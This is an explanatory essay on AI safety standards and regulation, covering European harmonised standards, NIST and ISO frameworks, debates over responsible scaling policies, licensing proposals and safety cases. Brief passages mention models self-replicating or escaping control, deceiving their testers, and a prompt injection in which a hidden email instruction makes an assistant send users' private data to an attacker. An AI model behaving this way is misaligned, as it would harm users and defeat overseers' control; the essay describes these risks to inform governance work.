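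EN 18286, a European standard on how AI providers manage quality, took about two years and was the fastest of its group. JTC 21 had adopted the proposal for it by September 2024, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. The enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. ISO standards usually take around three years. The European average is six years, which the European Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026).

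Anyone with relevant expertise can ask a national body to nominate them to a working group, though some bodies charge for membership. Drafting is unpaid and takes years, so it favours people whose employers will cover their time. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. They included representatives of consumers, trade unions, small businesses and children's rights groups. During an enquiry, members of the public can also comment through their national body without joining it.

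However, only the national bodies vote. European law gives unions and consumer groups the right to state an opinion on a draft, which a union presentation at a CEN-CENELEC (2026) seminar described as nice to have but with "limited teeth". Outsiders also find it hard to see who is influencing a text. The Commission told a complainant that it could not share JTC 21's minutes widely because of data protection and copyright. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's official complaints body, asked the Commission to make the drafting more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). One of the main arguments for standards bodies is that they allow wider participation than a company policy does, and this argument is weaker when the public cannot find out who took part.

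### What NIST, ISO and the IEC produced in 2023

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress had instructed it to write one. NIST is a government agency and not a consensus body, but it held workshops and took public comments on two drafts. The framework sorts the work of managing AI risk into four functions:

- Govern: decide who is responsible for AI risk, write policies, and train staff to follow them.
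- Map: establish what a system is for, who could be affected, and what might go wrong.
- Measure: choose tests and metrics for the risks on that map, and keep tracking them.
- Manage: rank the risks, decide whether to go ahead, and prepare to respond when something fails.

NIST broke these functions down into 72 outcomes that an organisation can aim for, all of them voluntary. In one passage, close to what Karnofsky wanted, NIST advises developers to safely stop developing and deploying any system that presents unacceptable risks, including catastrophic ones, until they can manage those risks. But NIST deliberately left each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, so the advice applies only when a developer has decided that its own system's risks are unacceptable.

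ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 23894 the following month. It adapts ISO 31000, their guidance on managing risk in any organisation, to AI and includes typical sources of AI risk, such as opaque models, a high degree of automation and poor training data. It consists of recommendations, so auditors cannot certify an organisation against it.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems, assess their possible effects on individuals and society, plan how to deal with the risks, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation may leave some out if it explains why. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

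A management standard, unlike a capability threshold, does not determine whether a developer should release a dangerous model. Suppose a developer finds that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. ISO/IEC 42001 would require it to assess the danger, write a treatment plan, and get the responsible managers to approve the plan and accept any remaining risk. If they accepted it, the developer could release the model and keep its certificate. The standard makes the problem hard to overlook and creates a record of who made the decision.

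### The European request and the presumption of conformity

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act, which was still a proposal. The request now covers ten subjects: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and the procedure for checking that a system conforms. All ten concern what the Act calls high-risk systems, which are mostly defined by their use, for example in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure.

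The Act's requirements are short and general, and legislators left the technical detail to the standards. CEN and CENELEC must add a table to each standard that matches its clauses to articles of the Act. The Commission then checks whether the standard meets the requirements it covers. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and regulators must presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with those articles, a rule lawyers call the presumption of conformity.

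For example, Article 17 of the Act requires a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants to have a quality management system. Without a harmonised standard, the firm has to work out what that means and persuade a regulator that its answer is good enough. With EN 18286, the firm can show that it followed the standard, and the regulator then needs evidence to conclude that it still falls short. The firm can instead prove compliance another way. Following EN 18286 creates no presumption that the firm meets the Act's requirements on accuracy or cybersecurity, which other standards have to cover.

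This is a stronger link to law than any company policy has. It gives firms a commercial reason to follow a voluntary standard and lets legislators pass a law before engineers have settled the details.

Europe could not simply reuse ISO's standards. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) allows drafters to build on international standards only if these are compatible with the AI Act's purpose, definitions and obligations. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 because ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover everything in Article 17. BSI explains in *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* that a firm already using ISO/IEC 42001 can use a mapping to extend its existing system. JTC 21 also declined to develop its risk management standard jointly with ISO and the IEC, because of what ETUC described as the "specificities of the European context".

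ISO 31000 helps an organisation deal with uncertainty that could affect its own objectives, whereas the Act protects people outside the organisation, such as an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects. A risk that is small for the firm can be serious for the applicant. The European drafters therefore had good reason to write new text, though writing it probably caused part of the delay that followed.

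### Attempts to bring in catastrophic risk

These documents contained little specific to models that might help build weapons or escape human control. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to add such material within NIST's framework by writing a "profile", which applies the framework to one industry or technology. The university's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published the full profile for general-purpose AI in November 2023.

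The profile keeps NIST's four functions. Under Map, developers look for ways a model could cause catastrophic harm and set thresholds for unacceptable risk. Under Measure, they have experts attack the model to find weaknesses, and they track important risks, including those nobody can measure yet. Under Manage, they use the results to decide whether to proceed, both before major stages of development and before release. The profile covers much of the same ground as a responsible scaling policy, in a structure that US agencies and many companies already used. But it was guidance from a university that no developer had to follow.

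Other groups worked on the committees' own texts. One was SaferAI, a small nonprofit led by Simeon Campos. Campos wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023) that by October 2023 he had spent about ten months working on AI standards in CEN-CENELEC and ISO/IEC committees. He worked with risk specialists from fields such as cars and medical devices. In November 2025, people from SaferAI attended JTC 21's meeting as members of their national delegations. They could argue for changes to a draft but had no vote of their own.

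The AI Standards Lab, another small nonprofit, prepares material that drafters can reuse. In 2024 its researchers published a long catalogue of sources of risk in general-purpose AI, with measures to address each. Such work can help a committee that is short of technical expertise. Commission officials told the Copenhagen meeting that this shortage was largely responsible for the delays.

JTC 21's members had contributed material for a catalogue of risks, but the working group set the catalogue aside to finish the main risk management standard sooner. ETUC reported that the group would return to it in 2026. The group therefore put the procedure for finding risks ahead of the list of risks, although people who fear a particular catastrophe might care most about the list.

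### Campos's criticism of responsible scaling policies

Campos thought responsible scaling policies had taken some good ideas from risk management but left out its core. In most dangerous industries, an organisation first decides how much risk it is prepared to accept, considering both likelihood and severity. It then identifies the threats, estimates the risk from each one, and reduces those above the limit. While the project runs, it monitors the risks and reports to the people exposed to them. A responsible scaling policy doesn't require anyone to state how much risk remains once the protections are in place.

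Campos used the example of METR's suggested limit for biological weapons. A model would reach the limit if it let most people with a life sciences degree develop such a weapon about as well as specialists with doctorates. Campos asked why the limit should be most of them, and whether 10% would be acceptable. Nobody can answer without first deciding how many deaths are tolerable, and at what probability. He also objected to Anthropic's statement that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world, because "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

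Nuclear regulators set numerical limits on risk. Campos cited the US requirement that a reactor design have a theoretical core damage frequency of no more than once in 10,000 years. Utilities ask for once in 100,000 years, and the best operating plants achieve about once in a million. Analysts began making such estimates in the 1970s, when serious accidents were too rare for them to calculate a failure rate from past events. Campos argued that AI companies could start the same way, using structured forecasts from experts.

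Suppose forecasters estimate a 10% chance that someone steals a certain model in a given year, a 5% chance that a stolen model reaches a group that wants to build a weapon, and a 2% chance that such a group then succeeds because of the model. Multiplying the three gives a risk of one in 10,000 a year. If the company had set its limit at one in 100,000, it would need to cut the risk tenfold, for instance by making theft ten times less likely. The company would then have a specific target that outsiders could question, rather than a vague duty to improve security.

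Campos also criticised the policies for covering too few threats. Chernobyl's engineers had not believed that such an accident was possible, and at Fukushima several things failed at once. Standard methods therefore include a systematic search for hazards before anyone decides what to test. A developer that tests for only a few abilities will learn little about other dangers, including abilities that are dangerous only in combination.

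Campos was harshest about METR's escape clause, which he called the "white knight clause", because he thought every leading AI company could find reasons to use it. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened form. He wanted companies to rename their policies "voluntary safety commitments" and state plainly that nobody had shown them to be sufficient. He also proposed that an independent body choose a panel to estimate, among other things, the yearly chance that each of several named countries would steal an ASL-3 model.

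ISO 31000 is a weaker model than nuclear regulation. Its text, which Campos quotes at length, calls for risk criteria, a definition of likelihood and a detailed analysis. But the organisation using the standard sets the criteria itself, in relation to its own objectives, and they need not be numerical. ISO 31000 also lists "taking or increasing the risk in order to pursue an opportunity" as an acceptable way to treat a risk, which gives companies a lot of room to justify taking risks. Campos conceded that most people in European standardisation considered the ISO standards weak, and that experts from the medical device industry considered them extremely weak. His best evidence comes from the nuclear industry, where a government regulator sets the limit and can refuse a licence.

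Some of his own numbers are also rough. He reported that forecasters and safety researchers around him put the yearly probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction several times above 1%, and as high as 5%. He did not say how many people he had asked or how they reached their figures. A regulator could not have used these estimates, though they show that some people close to the field were very worried.

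Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied the next day that he agreed existing policies were insufficient and did not think anyone disputed this. He saw the question as whether putting such policies into law would make stronger regulation easier later, and he thought it would, because AI's growing economic impact would keep giving legislators new chances to act. Campos had argued that dangerous systems might arrive before lawmakers had time to revise a weak first law.

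### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky answered this criticism in his December 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. He accepted that company policies were vague and poorly justified by the standards of mature industries, but he thought the critics were comparing them with rigorous policies that did not exist. He argued that a developer that dropped its preliminary policy would probably wait until the risks were clearer before adopting a rigorous one, and in other industries that wait had taken decades.

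He argued that nuclear plants and drugs are easier to assess than AI. An analyst assessing a reactor looks at a limited set of failures that could damage the core and release radioactivity. A drug company tests for health effects it has defined in advance. AI could contribute to many different harms, some of them speculative. Even for weapons alone, an assessor would need to know which steps a model makes easier, for which weapons and for whom, and whether safeguards would hold against those people. In 2024 there were no such incidents to study and no models that clearly posed the danger, and good data might not be available until models were already dangerous.

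The made-up calculation above illustrates his point. If each of its three estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the combined result could be off by a factor of 27. The yearly risk would lie between about one in 370 and one in 270,000. The company's limit of one in 100,000 falls inside that range, so the calculation cannot show whether the model is acceptable. The company might still learn from it that theft is the best place to start, which was part of Campos's case.

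Karnofsky proposed instead that companies release their policies early and revise them quickly. Google DeepMind had called its 2024 safety framework "exploratory", and OpenAI had labelled its own "Beta". He suggested that critics focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their policies and whether they list open questions and later resolve them.

This gives outsiders something they can check, but the early record was not very good. Karnofsky acknowledged that companies had published few revisions and that many had no such policy at all. Campos had already asked for an example of a field that greatly strengthened a weak framework within about five years. He could think of aviation, but there it took decades and many crashes. Karnofsky offered no such example and described what he hoped for as unprecedented. The method itself also does not ensure that a revision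 makes a policy stricter. Karnofsky disclosed in the essay that he had financial exposure to both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife.

He recognised that governments cannot revise laws the way companies revise policies, because every amendment reopens a political fight. He suggested that a law could require companies to publish risk practices with certain general features, such as outside audits, and let the companies decide the details. Governments could also set up expert institutes with limited powers, or give courts broad guidance on lawsuits over AI harms. Harmonised standards are another solution, because experts can update a standard without a change to the law, but this works only if the experts finish on time.

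### Where the drafting stood in late 2026

CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays to the European Commission in September 2024 and missed their original deadline. In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with a new one whose deadline was only ten weeks away, and they missed that deadline too.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard that received a favourable result in its enquiry would skip the final vote. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next edition. The two bodies aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A few weeks earlier, their boards had postponed new projects that the Commission had not requested, according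 to another issue of ETUC's newsletter (2025).

| Work | Planned date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All the standards in the Commission's request | April 2025, then 31 August 2025, then the end of 2026 | One in legal effect |
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Same | Adopted 12 July 2026; in legal effect from 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Same | Draft issued for enquiry in May 2026; German comments closed on 11 November |
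| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Enquiry by 27 August 2025 | Enquiry began 7 May 2026; publication forecast for January 2027 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | Enquiry by 12 February 2025 | Enquiry began 28 May 2026; publication forecast for May 2027 |
| The Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| The Act's rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
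| NIST's generative AI profile | 26 July 2024 | Published 26 July 2024 |

The forecasts for the two unfinished drafts come from iTeh Standards' catalogue entries for *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, three months before the forecast date for the standard on logging, transparency and oversight.

The late standards also delayed the law, even though the arrangement was meant to let the law move ahead before the engineering work was finished. EU legislators agreed in June 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the slow preparation of standards as one reason. The legislators found that compliance without the standards was a heavier burden than expected.

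The risk management draft is the best available test of whether this process delivers what Campos wanted. DIN's *AI Risk Management*, the German project record, dates the start of work to April 2024. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft, treats risk as the probability of harm together with its severity. It requires providers to search systematically for hazards, including foreseeable misuse. They must also judge the overall remaining risk as well as each risk separately, which addresses his worry about dangers that combine. On these points the draft is more thorough than the company policies he criticised.

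The draft is no more definite than they were about how much risk is acceptable. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". After two years of work, a recognised body had produced a better procedure but left the hardest decision to the company. That might be sensible in a standard that covers everything from hiring software to medical devices, since no single number would suit them all, but it means someone else would have to decide how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable.

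NIST was faster because it did not need the agreement of national delegations. President Biden's order of October 2023 gave it 270 days to write a profile for generative AI, and it published the profile on the last day. The profile covers 12 risks, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. On the same day, NIST issued draft guidance on preventing misuse of the most capable models, and it released a second draft in January 2025.

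President Trump revoked Biden's order five days after that second draft. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its risk framework. An agency can write standards quickly, but a new government can redirect its work at short notice. As a compromise, NIST announced a "zero drafts" project in 2025, in which its staff write a first text with public input and hand it to a standards body to take through the usual consensus procedure.

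The European process had barely started for frontier models. The AI Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the Commission had not requested any by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date. The Commission instead pointed developers to a code of practice, which does not carry the presumption of conformity.

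## The case for standards set and enforced by government

A developer can ignore an ISO standard, and a company's board can rewrite its own policy. People who wanted governments to set AI safety standards therefore saw voluntary ones mainly as preparation for regulation. In their view, a standard mattered because a law would one day require developers to meet it, and a regulator could then fine those that didn't or keep their models off the market.

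The idea gained prominent supporters in the United States in 2023. In May, Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that the government should set safety standards for dangerous capabilities, and suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, called for a licensing regime. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out in detail what such a regime might contain. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They welcomed self-regulation as a first step but did not expect it to be enough.

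### Why frontier models are hard to regulate

Many of the AI rules that governments were considering applied to particular uses, such as policing or running a power grid. Anderljung and colleagues argued that, for three reasons, such rules would miss some of the worst risks from frontier models.

Anderljung and colleagues called the first problem the unexpected capabilities problem. As developers train language models with more computing power, the models' overall error rate falls fairly smoothly, but some skills can appear abruptly. Researchers had seen this with unscrambling words, some kinds of arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi. Other researchers called these jumps a "mirage" created by all-or-nothing scoring, because progress looks gradual when nearly correct answers earn partial credit. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing results are often what matter, as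 when a self-driving car either crashes or does not, and that nobody knows in advance which partial score will predict the jump. Users also bring out new abilities after release, for instance by asking a model to reason step by step.

The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model they have released. Users find wording that gets around its refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send the attacker the user's private data. Developers cannot simply remove the dangerous skills, because writing propaganda takes the same skill as writing a company newsletter.

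The third reason was proliferation. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023 on condition that they did not share it, and within a week people had posted it on several websites. Rivals also catch up by building their own models. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it.

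The three problems are worse in combination. A developer might release a model without knowing what it can do, fail to prevent its misuse, and be unable to recall it once copies have spread. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could wait two decades, while deaths from hair dryers fell, before making protection compulsory. For AI, Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulators to step in during training, before a model had harmed anyone.

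### Standards, visibility and compliance

Their proposal had three parts. The first was a process in which AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives would help write and update standards. Companies would try out practices, and the best would become standards and eventually legal requirements.

The second was "regulatory visibility." Governments knew little about which models companies were training or what those models could do. Companies could begin by disclosing this voluntarily, and a law could later require them to register and report, as securities law requires public companies to publish their accounts. Regulators could also order audits and protect employees who reported dangerous practices. Because this information would attract spies, the paper recommended that regulators collect only what they needed and let few people see it.

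The third was a way to make developers comply. The mildest version was voluntary certification. A stronger one was a supervisory authority that could inspect companies, name those that broke the rules, fine them and, for the worst violations, bar them from the market. The strongest was a licence that a developer must obtain before it acts. Miles Brundage, one of the co-authors, later gave a similar list in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, where he wrote that governing frontier AI takes standards, incentives for the leading developers to follow them, and evidence that they do.

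A licence to deploy would work much like drug approval: the developer would have to show that a model met the standards before releasing it widely. Like METR later that year, the authors worried that a rule about release alone would not protect a model from theft before release. It would also miss a model that a company used only internally. They therefore also considered a licence to develop, which might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training began.

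Such licences are less common. In the United States, for example, anyone testing an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate, even though the flight is only for research. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing justified only for the riskiest work, and only where other approaches seemed inadequate. They did not want it for the models of 2023, which they thought did not yet pose severe enough risks. The Future of Life Institute went further, calling for legally binding requirements at each of several safety levels, both before training and before deployment. While governments put these requirements into law, it wanted an immediate pause on every system that did not meet them.

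A licensing law also has to specify which models it covers. Nobody could tell before training whether a model would be dangerous, so Anderljung and colleagues suggested using computing power as a rough guide. A law could exempt models trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Training at that threshold would cost about $100 million or more, and probably no developer had reached it by then. A company can calculate the number of operations before training starts, and if it can afford that much computing, it can probably afford to comply.

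Unlike Anthropic's measure of effective compute, a fixed threshold does not account for better training methods. If efficiency doubled every year, the threshold would have to fall to a quarter of its original level after two years to cover equally capable models. The authors suggested lowering it by a formula, as governments adjust sums of money for inflation. They were not confident in any definition, and some preferred one that did not depend on danger.

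### What the first standards would require

Anderljung and colleagues proposed four initial standards:

- **Risk assessment:** test the model during and immediately after training. The tests should cover dangerous abilities and also how reliably the model does what its developer and users intend, including whether it can deceive its testers. An ability counts as dangerous only if it makes serious harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model.
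- **Outside scrutiny:** give independent auditors and expert attackers enough access, time and money to examine the model properly, and pass their findings to a regulator or publish them.
- **Deployment rules:** follow a protocol, agreed in advance, that says how a developer may release a model with a given level of risk.
- **Monitoring:** repeat a lighter risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and before any large update. Be able to withdraw the model quickly, which a developer cannot do once it has published the weights.

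The third is the most specific, because the authors illustrated it with four kinds of model:

| Result of the assessment | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | Release it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person but has no new ideas | Restrict who can obtain the weights and monitor closely, perhaps for 12 months |
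| Severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps develop vaccines but could also help someone get around them | Check users' identities, restrict uses and fine-tuning, and test these safeguards |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Keep it unreleased, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

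This resembles Anthropic's ASL table, published two months later, but under this proposal a regulator could revoke a company's licence for breaking the rules, whereas Anthropic's staff would answer to their board. The second row allows the developer to release the model with some precautions even if the tests are inconclusive.

### How much experts agreed

To show that these measures had support, Anderljung and colleagues cited a survey that two of them had helped to run, reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Of the 92 experts invited to respond between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 (55.4%) did, including Karnofsky. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies, and most of the rest were at universities,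 think tanks or nonprofits.

Respondents rated 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85.2% agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed.

| Highest average agreement | Score | Lowest average agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 | Notify other AI companies before deployment | 0.4 |
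| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | Avoid releasing models far more capable than existing ones | 0.6 |
| Commission outside audits of models | 1.8 | Let rival companies' researchers examine models before deployment | 0.7 |
| Restrict how people can use powerful models | 1.8 | Notify people whom a model will harm | 0.9 |
| Hire outside experts to attack the model | 1.8 | Notify a government body before deployment | 0.9 |

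For each of the five most popular measures, 98% of respondents agreed at least somewhat. Respondents from AI companies supported the list as a whole more strongly than academics did, with an average score of 1.54 compared with 1.16.

These results support the proposed standards more than government enforcement. The top measures closely match the first two standards, but registering large training runs with a government body scored only 1.1, and notifying one before deployment scored 0.9. Company respondents gave notification 0.5, while academics gave it 1.5. The groups were too small for this difference to be statistically significant, but one might expect a lower score from company respondents because their employers would have to do the notifying. The survey also had no question about whether any of the measures should be law.

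Schuett and colleagues chose people for their expertise in AI safety and governance, and acknowledged that they had probably favoured people they knew, so the sample can't show what AI researchers in general believed. But a small group of specialists, many of them working for the companies concerned, did agree on a list of sensible things to do. The group was influential enough for its agreement to be useful to someone drafting a law.

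The statements were also vague, which the researchers thought had raised agreement. For example, 93% of respondents agreed that a company should pause if it detects "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. They would probably have been more divided if the statement had named the capability, the test and the length of the pause.

### How a standard becomes law

Schuett and colleagues thought this kind of agreement could contribute to formal standards and then to law. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung had already urged people worried about advanced AI to prepare for both steps. They argued that lawmakers would probably take their safety requirements from existing standards, and that they would leave out good ideas nobody had turned into standards.

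The last step in the United States is usually incorporation by reference, the method the CPSC used for hair dryers. An agency names a particular edition of a standard in its regulation and, if the Office of the Federal Register approves, the standard has the same legal force as if its full text were printed there. *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age* (Bremer, 2013) reported that the US Code of Federal Regulations contained more than 9,500 such references. Officials estimated that the Code would be six or seven times as long if all the incorporated material were printed in it.

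Legislators and agencies delegate the detail partly because they cannot write it themselves. Every agency official Bremer interviewed told her that without private standards bodies, their agency would lack the time, money or expertise to do its job. Companies often follow a standard already, which makes a new regulation based on it cheaper to obey and enforce. Congress wrote OMB's preference for voluntary consensus standards into law in 1995, in a statute that NIST's *Key Federal Law and Policy Documents* summarises.

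A company's own document can become law in the same way. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds a dangerous fault in a type of aircraft, it often orders repairs by citing the manufacturer's service manual. This is a partial precedent for turning parts of a responsible scaling policy into regulation, as Amodei suggested. However, the manual explains how to repair a fault that the FAA has already judged unsafe, while a scaling policy also defines what counts as unsafe. Bremer's account implies that the government should make that decision itself. She distinguishes technical standards, which agencies may borrow, from regulatory standards, which set the overall goal and which agencies should write. An agency could therefore borrow a method for testing whether a model helps people make weapons, but it would still have to set the limit on acceptable help itself.

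Incorporation has two other drawbacks. The first is that the public usually has to pay for a copy of an incorporated standard, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Code of Federal Regulations Incorporation by Reference*, and O'Keefe and colleagues noted that a copy often costs hundreds of dollars. The second, which is more serious for AI, is that incorporated standards are hard to update. An agency must name a fixed edition, and when the standards body publishes a better one, the agency normally has to propose a new rule and invite public comments before adopting it. Bremer found that US workplace safety rules still cited crane standards from the 1960s. Agencies have workarounds, such as choosing not to punish a company that follows the newer edition, but these are awkward when the old edition allows something that has since turned out to be dangerous.

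### Triggers, tests and bounties

*Safety standards*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes what the text of an AI safety law might look like. It divides a standard into a triggering condition, which tracks how dangerous a system is, and the obligations that apply when a system meets it. In one example, a developer whose system can replicate autonomously must spend at least 5% of its training costs on security audits over a month before deploying it.

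A trigger can depend on tests of the system or on a proxy for the dangerous capability, such as the computing power used in training. The post's definition of a capability includes anything that someone with unrestricted access and a fixed budget could get the system to do. As in Anthropic's policy, a safeguard that an attacker can cheaply remove therefore doesn't count as limiting a capability.

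The tests can give a yes-or-no result or a continuous score. A yes-or-no test might check whether a system working without help can beat every human team at a well-known hacking contest. A continuous test might measure how much money the system can persuade an average American to hand over in half an hour. According to the post, continuous tests are better because they make forecasting possible. Suppose three successive models obtain $5, $20 and $80. A regulator with a limit of $300 can see that the next model may well cross it, and can require precautions before training starts. A yes-or-no test with the same limit would have returned "no" for all three models, giving the regulator no warning.

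The post also proposes financial incentives to look for dangerous capabilities. A regulator would pay bounties to auditors who got a system to display one, since a tester on a fixed fee has little reason to keep trying after the first failures. A developer that skipped the required checks would pay a fine if anyone later showed that its system had the capability. If the checks cost $5 million, the fine is $100 million, and the developer thinks there is a 10% chance of being caught, it can expect to lose $10 million by skipping them, so even a developer that cares only about money would run the checks.

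This works when misuse appears gradually and the company can still pay. It is a weaker deterrent when a catastrophe is the first proof of a capability, because the developer may be bankrupt or the damage may far exceed any fine. For these cases, the post suggests requiring a safety argument before deployment, much as ARC Evals had proposed, which would make the developer responsible for showing that the model is safe instead of leaving auditors to prove that it is dangerous.

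### Making the developer prove that a model is safe

Researchers developed this idea further in 2024 under the name "safety case", a term from older industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear regulators formally introduced the method in 1965. Other industries adopted it after accidents made people doubt that companies thought hard enough about safety when they only had to follow design rules.

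*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explained that the reviewer of a safety case starts by assuming the system is unsafe. Under the 2023 deployment rules, a developer with inconclusive tests could release the model and monitor it, but under a safety case it cannot release the model until it has made its argument. The developer must also explain why a model that scores below the threshold in its own policy is safe, not just report the score.

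Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments into four kinds, which they expected developers to need roughly in this order as models improved:

1. Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
2. Control: the model might be able to, but monitoring and other barriers would stop it.
3. Trustworthiness: the model could get past the barriers but reliably behaves as intended.
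4. Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge it to be safe.

An inability argument begins with expert attackers, who list the ways a user or the model itself could cause a catastrophe and design tasks that those routes would require. Testers then train the model specifically on these tasks. If it still fails, the developer can argue that it could not cause a catastrophe or help a user cause one. This assumes that the attackers thought of everything that matters and that the model will not become much more capable while it is in use. Clymer and colleagues considered these assumptions hard to justify, and thought that strong arguments for much more powerful systems would probably need new research.

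A safety case also needs a definition of "safe enough". As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues used a yearly chance of less than one in ten million that a model would cause an event killing at least 1,000 people. Clymer and colleagues gave 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the period a system is in use. These figures differ by a factor of 10,000, though they do not measure quite the same thing. If a regulator let developers choose the number, its rules would have the same gap as the European risk management draft.

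Critics of safety cases in other industries worry that an author who sets out to prove a system safe will overlook reasons it isn't, and that a busy reviewer won't notice. The inquiry into the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft raised this concern. Clymer and colleagues therefore proposed paying independent experts to write an opposing "risk case", so that regulators would hear both sides, as in a trial.

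Specialists in the older industries were unimpressed by this. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, pointed out that the UK Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected risk cases. Their more basic objection was that developers mostly start AI safety cases after the model is finished and base them on testers having found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers make an engine safe through their decisions from the first design onwards, and testing is only one part of their argument that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues warned that unless AI developers work in a similar way, their safety cases might become "paper safety", documents that rubber-stamp a decision the company has already made. This criticism supports the development licences that Anderljung and colleagues had considered, because a regulator that first sees a model at release cannot influence how the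 company built it.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that governments would be writing rules before anyone knew what the rules should require. Anderljung and colleagues largely accepted this, writing that the field lacked a robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities and that early regulation could lock in bad practices. They proposed funding better tests and requiring reporting immediately, but delaying licensing until the risks were higher. They did not specify what evidence would show that the risks were high enough or who would decide, and companies and regulators would probably disagree about both.

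The missing tests were still a problem three years later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concluded that OpenAI's regulatory blueprint "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated ...". Requirements such as evaluations for severe risks depended on methods and definitions that did not yet exist. This is a reason to build the capacity to test before making a particular test compulsory. It applies less to registration and reporting, which do not require a mature science of evaluation and would help regulators develop one.

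Safety cases partly avoid the problem, because a law can require a convincing argument without prescribing the method. Buhl and colleagues thought this suited a field where experts had little confidence in any particular precaution. The drawback is that a developer can't know in advance whether an official will find its argument convincing, whereas it can check for itself whether it has followed a rule.

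Others object that licences would protect the companies that already lead, several of which employed people who helped write the proposal. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that licensing could concentrate power. They suggested exempting models below the computing threshold, subsidising smaller companies' compliance costs and using competition law against abuses. The exemption would spare almost every start-up and university, but not a company trying to catch up with the leaders, which would cross the threshold just as it became a serious competitor. Such a company would already be spending about $100 million on computing, and the licence would probably add a modest amount to that, so delay and uncertainty might hurt it more than the fees. Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on how dangerous the models are, which is why Anderljung and colleagues wanted to reserve licences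 for severe risks.

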